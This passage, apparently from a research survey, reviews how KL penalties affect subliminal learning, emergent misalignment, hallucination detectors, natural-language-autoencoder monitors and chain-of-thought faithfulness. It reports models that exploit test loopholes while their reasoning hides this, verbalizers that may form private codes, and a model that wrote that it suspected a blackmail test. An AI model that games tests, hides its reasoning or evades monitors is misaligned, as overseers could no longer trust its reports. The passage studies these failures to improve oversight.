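A model can also pick up a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called *subliminal learning*. For example, a teacher model told to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. This usually happens only if the student started from the same base model as the teacher.

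*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with a malicious teacher and compared defences. The student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, was trained on up to 10,000 number sequences and then answered eight open-ended questions 20 times each.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Accuracy on number sequences |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.6% | 99.9% |
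| KL penalty, strength 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| KL penalty, strength 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| KL penalty, strength 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| KL penalty, strength 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| Corridor penalty | 6.5% | 99.9% |

The KL penalty reduces misaligned answers only by making the student less accurate. At a strength of 5, it brought misaligned answers below 4 percent, but the student lost 12 points of accuracy on a task it mastered without the penalty.

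Part of the difficulty is that each sequence carries very little of the trait, which builds up gradually over many training steps. Liu and colleagues scored sequences by how much more likely the biased instructions made them, and this score barely predicted the effect of a single step (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27). When they sorted the sequences into ten groups and trained a student on each, the groups' average scores predicted the drift after 200 steps well (correlations of 0.77 to 0.85).

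### The corridor penalty

The last row of the table comes from penalising a single number that tracks the trait. To construct this number, Liu and colleagues write questions on which the trait would show, with some answers that express it and some that don't. They give the untrained model a range of system prompts, some of which call for the trait, and record the probability it assigns to each answer. They then use these probabilities to choose a weight for each answer, so that the weighted sum of log-probabilities best separates the prompts that call for the trait from the neutral ones.

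During training, the code recomputes this sum every five steps, without any special prompt, and subtracts its starting value. Call the result $\delta$. The penalty is

$$\lambda\left[\max(0,\ \delta - h)^2 + \max(0,\ -h - \delta)^2\right]$$

where $h$ is half the width of the corridor. Inside the corridor the penalty is zero and training proceeds as usual.

Suppose the set has one question, about favourite animals, and the sum is the log-probability of "owl" minus that of "dog". The sum starts at $-5 - (-2) = -3$. If training changes the two log-probabilities to $-3$ and $-2.2$, the sum is $-0.8$ and $\delta$ is 2.2. With $h = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the penalty is $0.05 \times 2^2 = 0.2$. The student can still change its predictions about numbers, which is why its performance on the number task drops so little.

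The shape of the corridor seems to matter less than what is measured. In the owl experiment, a plain squared penalty on $\delta$ held the preference to 2.1 percent and the corridor held it to 2.0 percent, compared with 15.4 percent without a penalty. But in tests of animal preferences with a Llama model, the corridor lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and in four of the five cases there had been almost no transfer to prevent.

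To use the method, a developer must already know which trait to look for, which prompts bring it out, and which answers would reveal it. That is feasible for a preference for owls or for open malice, but emergent misalignment surprised the people who found it. Liu and colleagues list unknown traits and deliberate evasion among the problems they haven't solved.

Even for a known trait, holding the measured drift at zero didn't fully prevent the behaviour. In the runs with a malicious teacher, $\delta$ ended at 0.00 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, but the students still gave misaligned answers 6.5 percent of the time. The untrained model had given none. The rate varied a good deal between the three runs (a standard deviation of 5.3 points), but the students evidently picked up some of the trait that the measurement didn't detect.

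### After the penalty stops

A KL penalty may only postpone emergent misalignment. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that a small amount of further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread again. That fits their finding that general misalignment is the easier and more stable solution, since training can settle into it once the penalty is removed. BLOCK-EM, a method that blocks particular internal features, has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues report that it suppressed misalignment in short runs, but the misalignment later returned, apparently by other routes through the network.

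Developers who release their models' weights can penalise drift during their own fine-tuning, but anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it further without that penalty.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a temporary penalty. Its strength stayed at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then fell steadily to zero. Five models learned to solve school mathematics problems from teacher models with a preference for one animal. The average probability of naming that animal rose by 3.3 percentage points without the penalty and by 0.9 points with it. Average gains in mathematics were almost the same, at 23.0 points without the penalty and 22.2 with it, although one Llama model gained 7 points less with the penalty. Schedules that applied the penalty late did worse than a constant penalty.

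Yanagisawa and colleagues averaged the animal's probability over all of training, which favours an early penalty over a late one. The traits they studied were also mild. A fondness for dragons does little to help a model reproduce mathematical solutions, so training puts little pressure on the model to acquire it once the penalty fades. In a dataset of harmful advice, every example rewards harmful advice throughout training. This difference probably explains why a temporary penalty worked for the mild traits but not for harmful advice.

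### Drift from ordinary tasks

Training a model on harmless data can still change how it behaves outside the subject of that data. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming. They then measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and willingness to accept shutdown.

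Supervised fine-tuning moved these measures by 5.0 percentage points on average, with individual shifts ranging from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 18. About as many improved as got worse. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks moved them by 1.5 points.

The researchers then added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning for two 3-billion-parameter models and took 112 more detailed measurements at each strength.

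| Penalty strength | Average shift (percentage points) | Measurements that clearly shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 32 of 112 |
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 33 of 112 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 27 of 112 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 13 of 112 |

A strong penalty halved the average shift, and a weak one made little difference. The penalty also undid some of the improvements.

Stopping training early would not have prevented much of the damage. One model eventually lost 11.8 points on an instruction-following test, and it had already lost 7.4 of them by the first checkpoint the researchers examined.

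Elcock and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves alignment better than supervised fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning includes a KL penalty. But their comparison doesn't isolate the training method. The supervised runs used a learning rate two to four times as high as the reinforcement learning runs, and other work has found that forgetting depends mainly on the learning rate. The reinforcement learning runs also included a small KL penalty. The team ran each combination of model, method and dataset only once.

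### Which prompts the penalty covers

A KL penalty on a language model is an average over a set of prompts that the developer chooses. Kaczér, Elcock and Yanagisawa, each working with colleagues, computed it on the examples that the model was learning from. This is convenient, but it makes the penalty work directly against the training. To learn that "4 + 2" equals 8, a model has to depart from its baseline on the same prompts where the penalty discourages it from doing so.

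It also guarantees nothing about other prompts. A model could match its baseline on all coding requests and still answer medical questions in any way. In practice the penalty affects other prompts too, probably because fine-tuning doesn't treat prompts separately. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that they moved in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated questions. The directions tended to be more similar for questions that the original model represented much like the training prompts.

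In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice but computed the KL penalty on about 300 separate examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model could then learn the medical task without being penalised, as long as it stayed close to its baseline on the other examples. Of the seven methods they tried, this penalty and a version of DPO gave the best trade-offs between learning the task and behaving well on general questions.

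Adding the same 300 examples to the training data made general behaviour slightly worse. Giving them extra weight improved it but reduced performance on the medical task. Other people had written the replies in those examples, so a model trained on them learned the habits of that dataset, whereas the penalty made the model keep its own. If the replies had come from the reference model, training on them would have been much more similar to applying the penalty, because the average training loss on text sampled from the reference model $\rho$ equals $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$ plus a constant, so minimizing one minimizes the other.

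Kaczér and colleagues got far better results from mixing in a similar number of examples (5 percent of 5,400, or 270), but theirs covered a wide range of subjects. Azarbal and colleagues also saw an improvement when they switched to a more varied collection, so the variety of the examples seems to matter a good deal.

Protection also depends on how close the examples are to the behaviour at risk. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. Some training prompts included a proposed answer, which was always right, and asked for confirmation. The model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong, about mathematics and also about capital cities and medicine. Examples of the assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities offered some protection elsewhere, but only examples about common divisors prevented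 the model from agreeing with wrong answers about common divisors. Results varied widely over six runs.

A developer can also search for useful examples. Kaczér and colleagues selected the data in the last row of the first table using models that they had deliberately misaligned on other subjects. They looked for harmless replies to which those models assigned much lower probability than the original model did, then dropped refusals, which had made the trained model's answers less coherent. The method worked on insecure code even though they had misaligned the models using only bad legal, medical and security advice. The same search could be used to choose prompts for a KL penalty, but they did not test this.

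The choice of prompts also determines what a reported KL figure can reveal. Before training, the smaller Qwen model gave misaligned answers to 0.08 percent of the general questions. After training on insecure code the rate was 4.0 percent. By the bound on rare events, that increase requires an average divergence on those questions of at least

$$0.04\log\frac{0.04}{0.0008} + 0.96\log\frac{0.96}{0.9992} \approx 0.12 \text{ nats per answer}$$

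For the model trained on bad legal advice, which reached 25.3 percent, the minimum is about 1.2 nats. Both minimums are far below the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for a short continuation, so that budget would not have ruled out either result. In an answer of 100 tokens, 0.12 nats is about 0.001 nats per token, which a developer could easily mistake for noise. A developer who logged the divergence on general questions would still have seen at least that much, but one who logged it only on the training examples might have seen nothing unusual.

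## Do monitors with a trusted start stay accurate?

A monitor can stay close to its starting point without being accurate. With the staged classifier that Oldfield and colleagues built, an overseer can always go back to the frozen linear probe and its known error rate. Two other monitors, one that detects fabricated facts and one that describes a model's activations in English, rely on a KL penalty during training. Neither penalty depends on whether the monitor's reports are true.

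### A detector inside the model it watches

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a detector that flags invented names, dates and citations as a language model writes them. They collected about 25,000 answers from five open models and had Claude Sonnet 4 use web search to check and label details in them. To test the labelling, the researchers planted errors in passages based on Wikipedia. It caught 80.6 percent of the errors but also flagged 15.8 percent of the unaltered entities.

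The simplest version of the detector is a linear probe near the top of the network, which gives each token $i$ a probability $p_i$ of belonging to something fabricated. A stronger version adds LoRA adapters to the layers below the probe, so that training can also change the activations it reads. But those layers belong to the model that is writing the answer, so the adapters change its answers too. To limit this, the researchers added a drift penalty:

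$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}$ measures the detector's errors, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the adapted model and a frozen copy of the original. Dividing the loss by $1-\lambda$ shows that $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ corresponds to $\beta$. This ratio is about 0.01 when $\lambda$ is 0.01, and 1 when $\lambda$ is 0.5.

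The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random fabricated entity above a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's, and MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| Set-up | Detection (AUC) | KL per token (nats) | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe only | 0.854 | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
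| Adapters, no penalty | 0.894 | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.894 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.890 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% |
| Language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.894 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
| Language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.888 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% |

The KL penalty with $\lambda$ at 0.5 removed about 96 percent of the divergence and kept 90 percent of the adapters' advantage over the linear probe. The weak penalty halved the divergence but did not improve the answers.

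The win rate of 52.8 percent probably doesn't mean the adapters improved the model. At $\lambda = 0.9999$, where the adapted model should be almost identical to the original, the win rate was 46.3 percent. Both figures differ from 50 percent by more than their stated margins of error, which suggests that the margins are too narrow.

### Why the KL penalty beat a language-modelling penalty

The alternative in the last two rows was to keep training the model to predict the next token of ordinary text. At $\lambda = 0.5$ this preserved MMLU accuracy, but the model diverged slightly more from the original than it did with the weaker version of the same penalty. Obeso and colleagues attribute this kind of result to overfitting.

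The two penalties pull the model toward different targets. The language-modelling loss pulls it toward the source of the text, as do the harmless examples that Azarbal and colleagues added to their training data. Only about 10,000 of the 25,000 training answers came from Llama 3.1 8B, and a model can also lower this loss by memorizing particular answers.

The KL penalty is lowest when the adapted model equals the original. If the adapters start at zero, the penalty's gradient is zero at the first step, so it affects training only after the model has changed. The language-modelling loss moves the model toward the training text from the first step.

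### What the penalty protects

The divergence compares two sets of next-token probabilities. It doesn't include the detector's scores $p_i$, and there is no reference detector to keep them close to. The penalty therefore limits the drift of the host, which is the model that the detector monitors. The detector itself learns to match the labels, including the wrong ones.

How accurate the detector stayed depended mainly on its training data. Its AUC for the 8B model was 0.896 on unseen medical questions, about the same as on familiar kinds of prompt, and 0.885 on mathematics problems, which often have no names or dates to check. However, linear probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, and keeping the host close to its baseline can't make up for those missing examples.

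Even the best detectors miss many fabricated entities. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10 percent of real entities in long answers, the detector for the 8B model caught 68 percent of the fabricated ones, and the detector for a 70B model caught 72 percent. Obeso and colleagues also had the 70B model stop and decline to answer whenever the detector scored a token above 0.5. The model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27.9 to 50.4 percent, but the share of questions it answered fell from 76.1 to 19.1 percent. Out of every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 and right answers fell from about 21 to 10.

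The host's protection is also limited. An average of 0.0046 nats per token adds up to 2.3 nats over a 500-token answer. By the earlier bound on rare events, a policy with that much divergence could do something about 20 percent of the time even if its baseline does it only once in a million times. The researchers measured the divergence on text written by the original model, so the figure might miss changes that appear only after the adapted model has started an answer differently.

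Some of the drift may have been an improvement. In a few examples with a weak penalty and the probe on the last layer, the adapted host expressed uncertainty where the original had confidently made up an answer. A penalty strong enough to preserve the host's behaviour would presumably suppress this change too.

A developer who wants no drift in the host could run the adapted model separately, as a monitor that reads the host's text. Detectors built on one model usually worked nearly as well on another model's answers, with an AUC 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The drawback is having to run a second model, which the built-in detector avoids.

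### Putting activations into words

A probe outputs a number, so it can measure only what its designers chose to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic built a monitor that writes English instead, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). This monitor, a *natural language autoencoder*, consists of two language models trained together. The *verbalizer* receives one activation from the monitored model, inserted into its prompt in place of a word, and writes a short explanation of it. The *reconstructor* is trained to predict the original activation from the explanation alone.

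The reward for an explanation $z$ of an activation $h$ depends on how close the prediction $\hat h(z)$ comes:

$$r(h,z) = -\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2$$

In the open versions, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations by ordinary regression. (The training code also takes a logarithm in the reward, a leftover from an earlier version of the method.)

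The researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error}}{\text{squared error from always guessing the mean}}$$

A value of 0.7 means the reconstructor's error is 30 percent of what it would be if it always gave the average activation. The reward doesn't require the explanation to be in English or to be true.

### The warm start and the penalty

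Copies of the watched model make poor verbalizers at first because they haven't been trained on inputs where an activation replaces a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give them a *warm start*. They cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be thinking about at each one. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this stage, the reconstructions explain 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then raises that to 60 to 80 percent.

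During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) specifies that the penalty measures drift from the verbalizer as it stood after the warm start. The verbalizer is therefore anchored in the same way as the policies in earlier sections, and its baseline comes from Claude's guesses.

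Some early runs without a warm start produced garbled text even as the variance explained went up. With a warm start, the explanations stayed readable and kept Claude's format of short paragraphs with bold headings, although the writing got steadily worse.

To check for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The variance explained fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. These changes would have broken a code that depended on exact wording. Still, the researchers think the text would probably turn into such a code eventually under enough optimization pressure.

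Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a similar method and described it in March 2026 in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. He first trained his verbalizer on about 50,000 examples of answering questions about activations or predicting the nearby words. His KL penalty, however, measured drift from the plain language model, Qwen3-8B, rather than from the verbalizer at the start of reinforcement learning. This keeps the text coherent but doesn't stop the verbalizer from drifting away from what it learned in the warm start.

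Given an activation from a story about Alice giving apples to Bob, Chalnev's verbalizer described Sarah giving away marbles. The description was fluent and got the structure of the event right, but the details were wrong. A search using the reconstructor picked the right activation for a description out of a thousand 95.7 percent of the time. But on all six yes-or-no questions, such as whether a passage was positive or about sport, linear probes on the activations beat a language model that read the descriptions.

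The descriptions also conveyed little about a passage's language, because Chalnev had trained the verbalizer only on English text. For activations from the last token, the reader of the descriptions was right about the language 51 percent of the time, little better than chance, while a probe was right 99.5 percent of the time. Adding other languages to the training data raised the reader's accuracy to 78.5 percent.

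### Changing the start

If the warm start keeps explanations readable, it might also determine whether they are true. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B in summer 2026, using Anthropic's released code with a fifth as many documents and changing the descriptions that Claude wrote for the warm start.

In one run, every description ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to every explanation, but reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. In another run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. The share of explanations mentioning Carthage fell to 9 percent after 100 steps and 0.6 percent after 200. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so words that were the same for every activation wasted space.

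These results are reassuring about irrelevant content, but they also show that the penalty for drifting from the warm start was weak. If the verbalizer wrote the Carthage sentence 99.9 percent of the time after the warm start, a version that never writes it has drifted by at least 6.9 nats. The reconstruction reward easily outweighed the penalty for that much drift.

The more important run began with false descriptions. To write them, Claude identified what mattered in each passage and then wrote something related but untrue. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 split the verbalizers' explanations into separate claims and judged how many were plausible, meaning true of the passage.

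| Warm start | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning made the autoencoder with the false start very slightly more truthful and the one with the ordinary start much less truthful. The two ended up with nearly the same reconstruction score, although one made plausible claims about ten times as often as the other.

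In a quick follow-up, the verbalizer started by trying to quote the last 64 tokens of the passage. It did this badly, and explained only 19 percent of the variance after the warm start. By the end of training it explained 67 percent, about the same as with an ordinary start. The start did have a large effect on the form of the explanations, which were by then loose imitations of the passage. For a text about paleo recipes, the verbalizer wrote a rambling paragraph about paleo cookbooks that correctly ended on "macaron".

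### Did the errors grow or stay level?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizers made false claims about the text at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat during training. This seems to conflict with the fall from 21 to 7.6 percent on Qwen.

Anthropic worked with Claude models up to Opus 4.6, while the replication used a 7-billion-parameter model and a small set of documents. Anthropic's verbalizers could also write up to about 500 tokens, so there was less pressure to pack each explanation with cues. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder explained 61 percent of the variance in activations, less than the one on Qwen, but its claims were true far more often. About 64 percent of its claims about a text's theme were supported, compared with 28 percent of those about named entities and 24 percent of those about finer details.

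The measures differ too. In Anthropic's detailed analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out verifiable claims and judged each one. The replication's judge, a stronger model, could give partial credit and scored nonsensical claims as zero. More claims may become nonsensical as the writing gets worse, which would lower the plausible share even if the rate of clear falsehoods stayed the same. Scoring the same checkpoints with both judges would show how much of the disagreement comes from the difference in judging.

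A third set of measurements supports the replication, at least for small models. Lek and colleagues reran the method on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B, with a DeepSeek model as the judge. The share of claims that the source text contradicted or didn't support rose during training and ended between 78 and 84 percent. The explanations also became more useful during training, in that a reader who saw only the explanation got better at answering questions about the passage, even questions that required telling the passage apart from a very similar one.

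The same judge rated 92.6 percent of claims from Anthropic's released Qwen autoencoder as unsupported or contradicted, and about 76 percent of claims from its released Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B autoencoders. The remaining 7.4 percent for Qwen is very close to the replication's 7.6 percent. The claims' truthfulness therefore seems to vary a good deal with the watched model, though most claims lacked support even for the larger open models.

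All three groups checked claims against the text the model was reading, which was all they could easily check. This doesn't fully cover what an overseer wants to know. If a model is planning to end a poem with "rabbit", an explanation that mentions the plan may be right even though the text so far doesn't support it. A high error rate on claims about the text is a reason to doubt claims about the model's plans, but it doesn't show that they are false.

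### How false explanations can reconstruct well

Suppose a verbalizer wrote "cat" wherever it should write "dog", and the reverse, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. Every reconstruction would be as good as before, but a person reading the explanations would be misled every time. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves the general point. If $V$ is the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor and $\tau$ any consistent relabelling of texts that can be undone, then

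$$(R\circ\tau^{-1})\big((\tau\circ V)(h)\big) = R(V(h))$$

Both pairs get the same reconstruction score, so no score, however high, can guarantee what a reader will learn from the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes a similar argument in philosophical terms, that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

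A KL penalty can break this tie, because the reference verbalizer gives the two texts different probabilities. If the reference almost never produces "cat" when describing a dog, swapping the words greatly increases the divergence. The penalty therefore helps preserve the words' ordinary meanings, which the reconstruction reward cannot do.

The penalty can keep a monitor's output readable, but it does much less to keep details accurate when the reference verbalizer was only guessing at them. Suppose that for the story about Alice, the reference writes "Alice" 2 percent of the time and "Sarah" 3 percent of the time. A verbalizer that always writes "Alice" is 3.9 nats from the reference, and one that always writes "Sarah" is 3.5 nats from it. The penalty is slightly smaller for the wrong name because "Sarah" is just as good English and a little more common.

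False claims may also help the reconstructor because they are usually related to the text. "Sarah" and "marbles" still convey a girl and some things to count. A few true details may provide most of the useful information. In the replication, even the deliberately false descriptions usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each description, which is about the last token, explained 67 percent of the variance after 540 steps.

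### What a reader can recover

Denamganaï also tested the released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B on about 95 conversations each. The test measures how well a monitor can tell a true account of a conversation from false ones. A gain of 0 percent means the monitor did no better than with evidence from the wrong conversation, and 100 percent means it always ranked the true account first.

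Monitors using Qwen's explanations, or its activations through the reconstructor, gained 58 to 74 percent when the false accounts described other conversations. When the false accounts changed only one or two claims, a language model gained 12 percent from reading Qwen's explanations and about 25 percent from reading Gemma's. The same model gained 92 to 100 percent from reading the transcript.

Denamganaï tested whether the verbalizer and reconstructor shared a private code by using a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. For Qwen, the new reconstructor did as well with the explanations as the original. For Gemma, the original did better, which suggests some private convention. But a private code can't be the main problem, since readers failed to separate true accounts from similar false ones with both autoencoders. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also distinguishes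 an explanation's score under its own reconstructor from its score under an independent one.

Another of Denamganaï's tests matters more, because an overseer who has the transcript doesn't need an explanation of it. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and a second run without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the answer. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether it had. The explanations never mentioned the hint, and monitors reading them recovered little of this information.

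These results come from fairly small models, and Anthropic has found uses for its own autoencoders despite their errors. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's explanations referred to that language long before the model switched, which led researchers to training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that an automated auditor, without seeing the training data, found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model 12 to 15 percent of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3 percent without one.

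In these cases the explanations provided leads, and the conclusions rested on other evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which are more often true. They also found that explanations can miss a suspicion the model has put in writing. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but explanations of the tokens right beside those remarks didn't show the suspicion. An overseer therefore shouldn't treat explanations that show no problem as proof that there is none.

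### Changing the reward instead

Lek and colleagues kept the verbalizer's warm start and a KL penalty but replaced the reward. In the original method, the reconstructor makes a single guess, so the verbalizer gets no reward for ruling out possibilities unless that changes the best guess. Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half the options, but the best guess stays at zero, because the average of left and right is the same as the average of all four. Their version, Flow-NLA, trains the reconstructor to model the whole range of activations that fit an explanation, and rewards the verbalizer for narrowing that range.

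The table shows the share of claims that the source text contradicted or didn't support.

| Watched model | Anthropic's released version | Rerun with original reward | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 8B | none released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The explanations were about as useful as before, and the writing had fewer defects. The reconstructor's warm start also had to change, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the reward's effect. Flow-NLA mostly prevented errors from growing during training, but it didn't remove the ones already there after the warm start, and well over half of the claims still lacked support.

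## Is an anchored model easier to oversee?

Overseers can learn about a model from its activations and from its *written reasoning*, the chain of thought it writes before its answer. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to look for reward hacking during the training of a frontier reasoning model. They report that a monitor did much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.

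Anchoring might help by keeping the reasoning readable, and by letting overseers study only what changed with tools they already have.

### Keeping written reasoning readable

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers doesn't directly reward readable reasoning. Jose examined 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often filled their reasoning with nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, then gave coherent answers. The Claude models' reasoning was easier to read. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less legible reasoning, and legibility was worse on harder questions.

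The unreadable parts of the reasoning may help the model reach correct answers. When Jose cut the reasoning off at a legibility threshold, accuracy fell by 53 percent, though some of that loss could come from the reasoning being shorter.

A KL penalty discourages such text. Suppose the reference model gives a nonsensical token a probability of one in a million, and the trained policy always writes it. Each such token adds 13.8 nats to the KL divergence. If $\beta$ is 0.02 and the penalty is subtracted from the reward, 20 of these tokens lower the reward by about 5.5 points, which would more than cancel a reward of 4 points for a correct program. The penalty per token could fall once the nonsense has begun, because the reference model may assign a higher probability to further nonsense, as happened with Mixtral and the silent teacher.

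This argument is sound within its limits, but Jose's study doesn't test it, because the models differ in much more than anchoring. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), DeepSeek is among the developers that use this kind of penalty in training. If R1 was trained with one, it was too weak to keep the model's reasoning readable.

Readable reasoning can also be useless to an overseer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding correct answers does not ensure that a model's reasoning affects its answer, or that an outside reader could reach the same answer from the reasoning. Measures of both improved during reinforcement learning when supervised training came first, which suggests that a good starting point can help by itself.

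### Loopholes that the reasoning doesn't mention

The most direct evidence on anchoring and written reasoning comes from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026). The team, at UK AISI, tried to repeat an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave elsewhere. They trained open models on programming problems with three known loopholes. A program could exit early with a signal that means success, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or add a file that changes how the testing tool behaves.

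The system prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. It also stressed that the model's reasoning must match its output. The model earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 point for putting its reasoning in the right format. Cheating earned no points of its own, but the model could solve fewer than 2 percent of the problems without it.

In experiments by Golechha and colleagues, models learned to cheat at most of the penalty strengths tested, and they learned faster with weaker penalties. In two runs that differed only in the penalty, the model trained with a $\beta$ of 0.02 more often cheated without mentioning it. Its reasoning would contain a real attempt at an algorithm, but its code would then use a loophole. The team explicitly declined to claim an effect from two runs.

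UK AISI returned to the question in June, in *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*. It trained Olmo 32B with the KL penalty weight $\beta$ set to 0 and to 0.02, using three random seeds. A language model compared the reasoning with the code and labeled the reasoning *unfaithful* if only one of them involved a loophole. Olmo learned to cheat with and without the penalty, and its reasoning was less faithful with the penalty in every seed. The same happened in a single pair of runs with Qwen2.5 32B, where about 70 percent of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly all of it was unfaithful with the penalty.

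The Qwen figure shows that silent cheating doesn't require a KL penalty. Olmo 32B also cheated silently in one of the March experiments, after training on synthetic documents about the loopholes, and those runs seem to have had no penalty. The June comparison therefore supports only the claim that a KL penalty makes silent cheating more common in this setting.

### A hidden reward for ordinary reasoning

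UK AISI's explanation is that the per-token penalty acts as an extra reward for reasoning that the reference model would be likely to write. The reference model normally reasons about how to solve a programming problem and is unlikely to write a plan to fool the tests, so writing one lowers the reward. Passing the tests earns the same 4 points whether or not the reasoning mentions the loophole, so even a small penalty can determine which kind of reasoning the model learns. In these runs, the KL term made up only about 2 to 3 percent of the loss.

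Consistent with this, the measured divergence on the reasoning tokens was much lower in a run with unfaithful reasoning than in one where the researchers had rewarded faithful reasoning.

The explanation holds only if the model can use a loophole without first working it out in writing, which was easy here because the prompt described all three loopholes. If a model has to reason in writing to find an exploit, the reward for passing the tests should preserve that reasoning despite the penalty. Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models have more trouble evading monitors when the misbehaviour needs real reasoning. But when UK AISI gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini several sets of tasks with known exploits, the models could almost always find the exploits without written reasoning.

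How the code applies the penalty may also matter. Suppose the reference model mentions the loophole in 1 percent of its attempts. It uses the loophole in half of the attempts that mention it and in one in a thousand of those that don't. The table compares two policies that always use the loophole.

| | Always mentions the loophole | Never mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence in the reasoning (nats) | 4.6 | 0.01 |
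| Divergence in the code (nats) | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| Total | 5.3 | 6.9 |

A penalty on the whole answer would favour a model that cheats openly, because code that exploits a loophole is much less surprising after reasoning that announces it. GRPO's penalty instead pulls each token toward what the reference model would write next, given the text so far. Leaving the exploit out of the reasoning makes the later code more surprising, but GRPO's penalty doesn't count that against the reasoning, so it pushes the model not to mention the exploit. UK AISI's runs used a penalty like GRPO's, which may account for part of the effect.

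Counting the whole answer wouldn't help with every loophole. If the reference model used a loophole in one out of ten silent attempts, the silent cheater's total would be only 2.3 nats, and silence would incur the smaller penalty under either method.

### Penalizing only the output, or rewarding honesty

One fix is to leave the reasoning out of the penalty. When UK AISI applied the penalty only to the final code, the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by about half.

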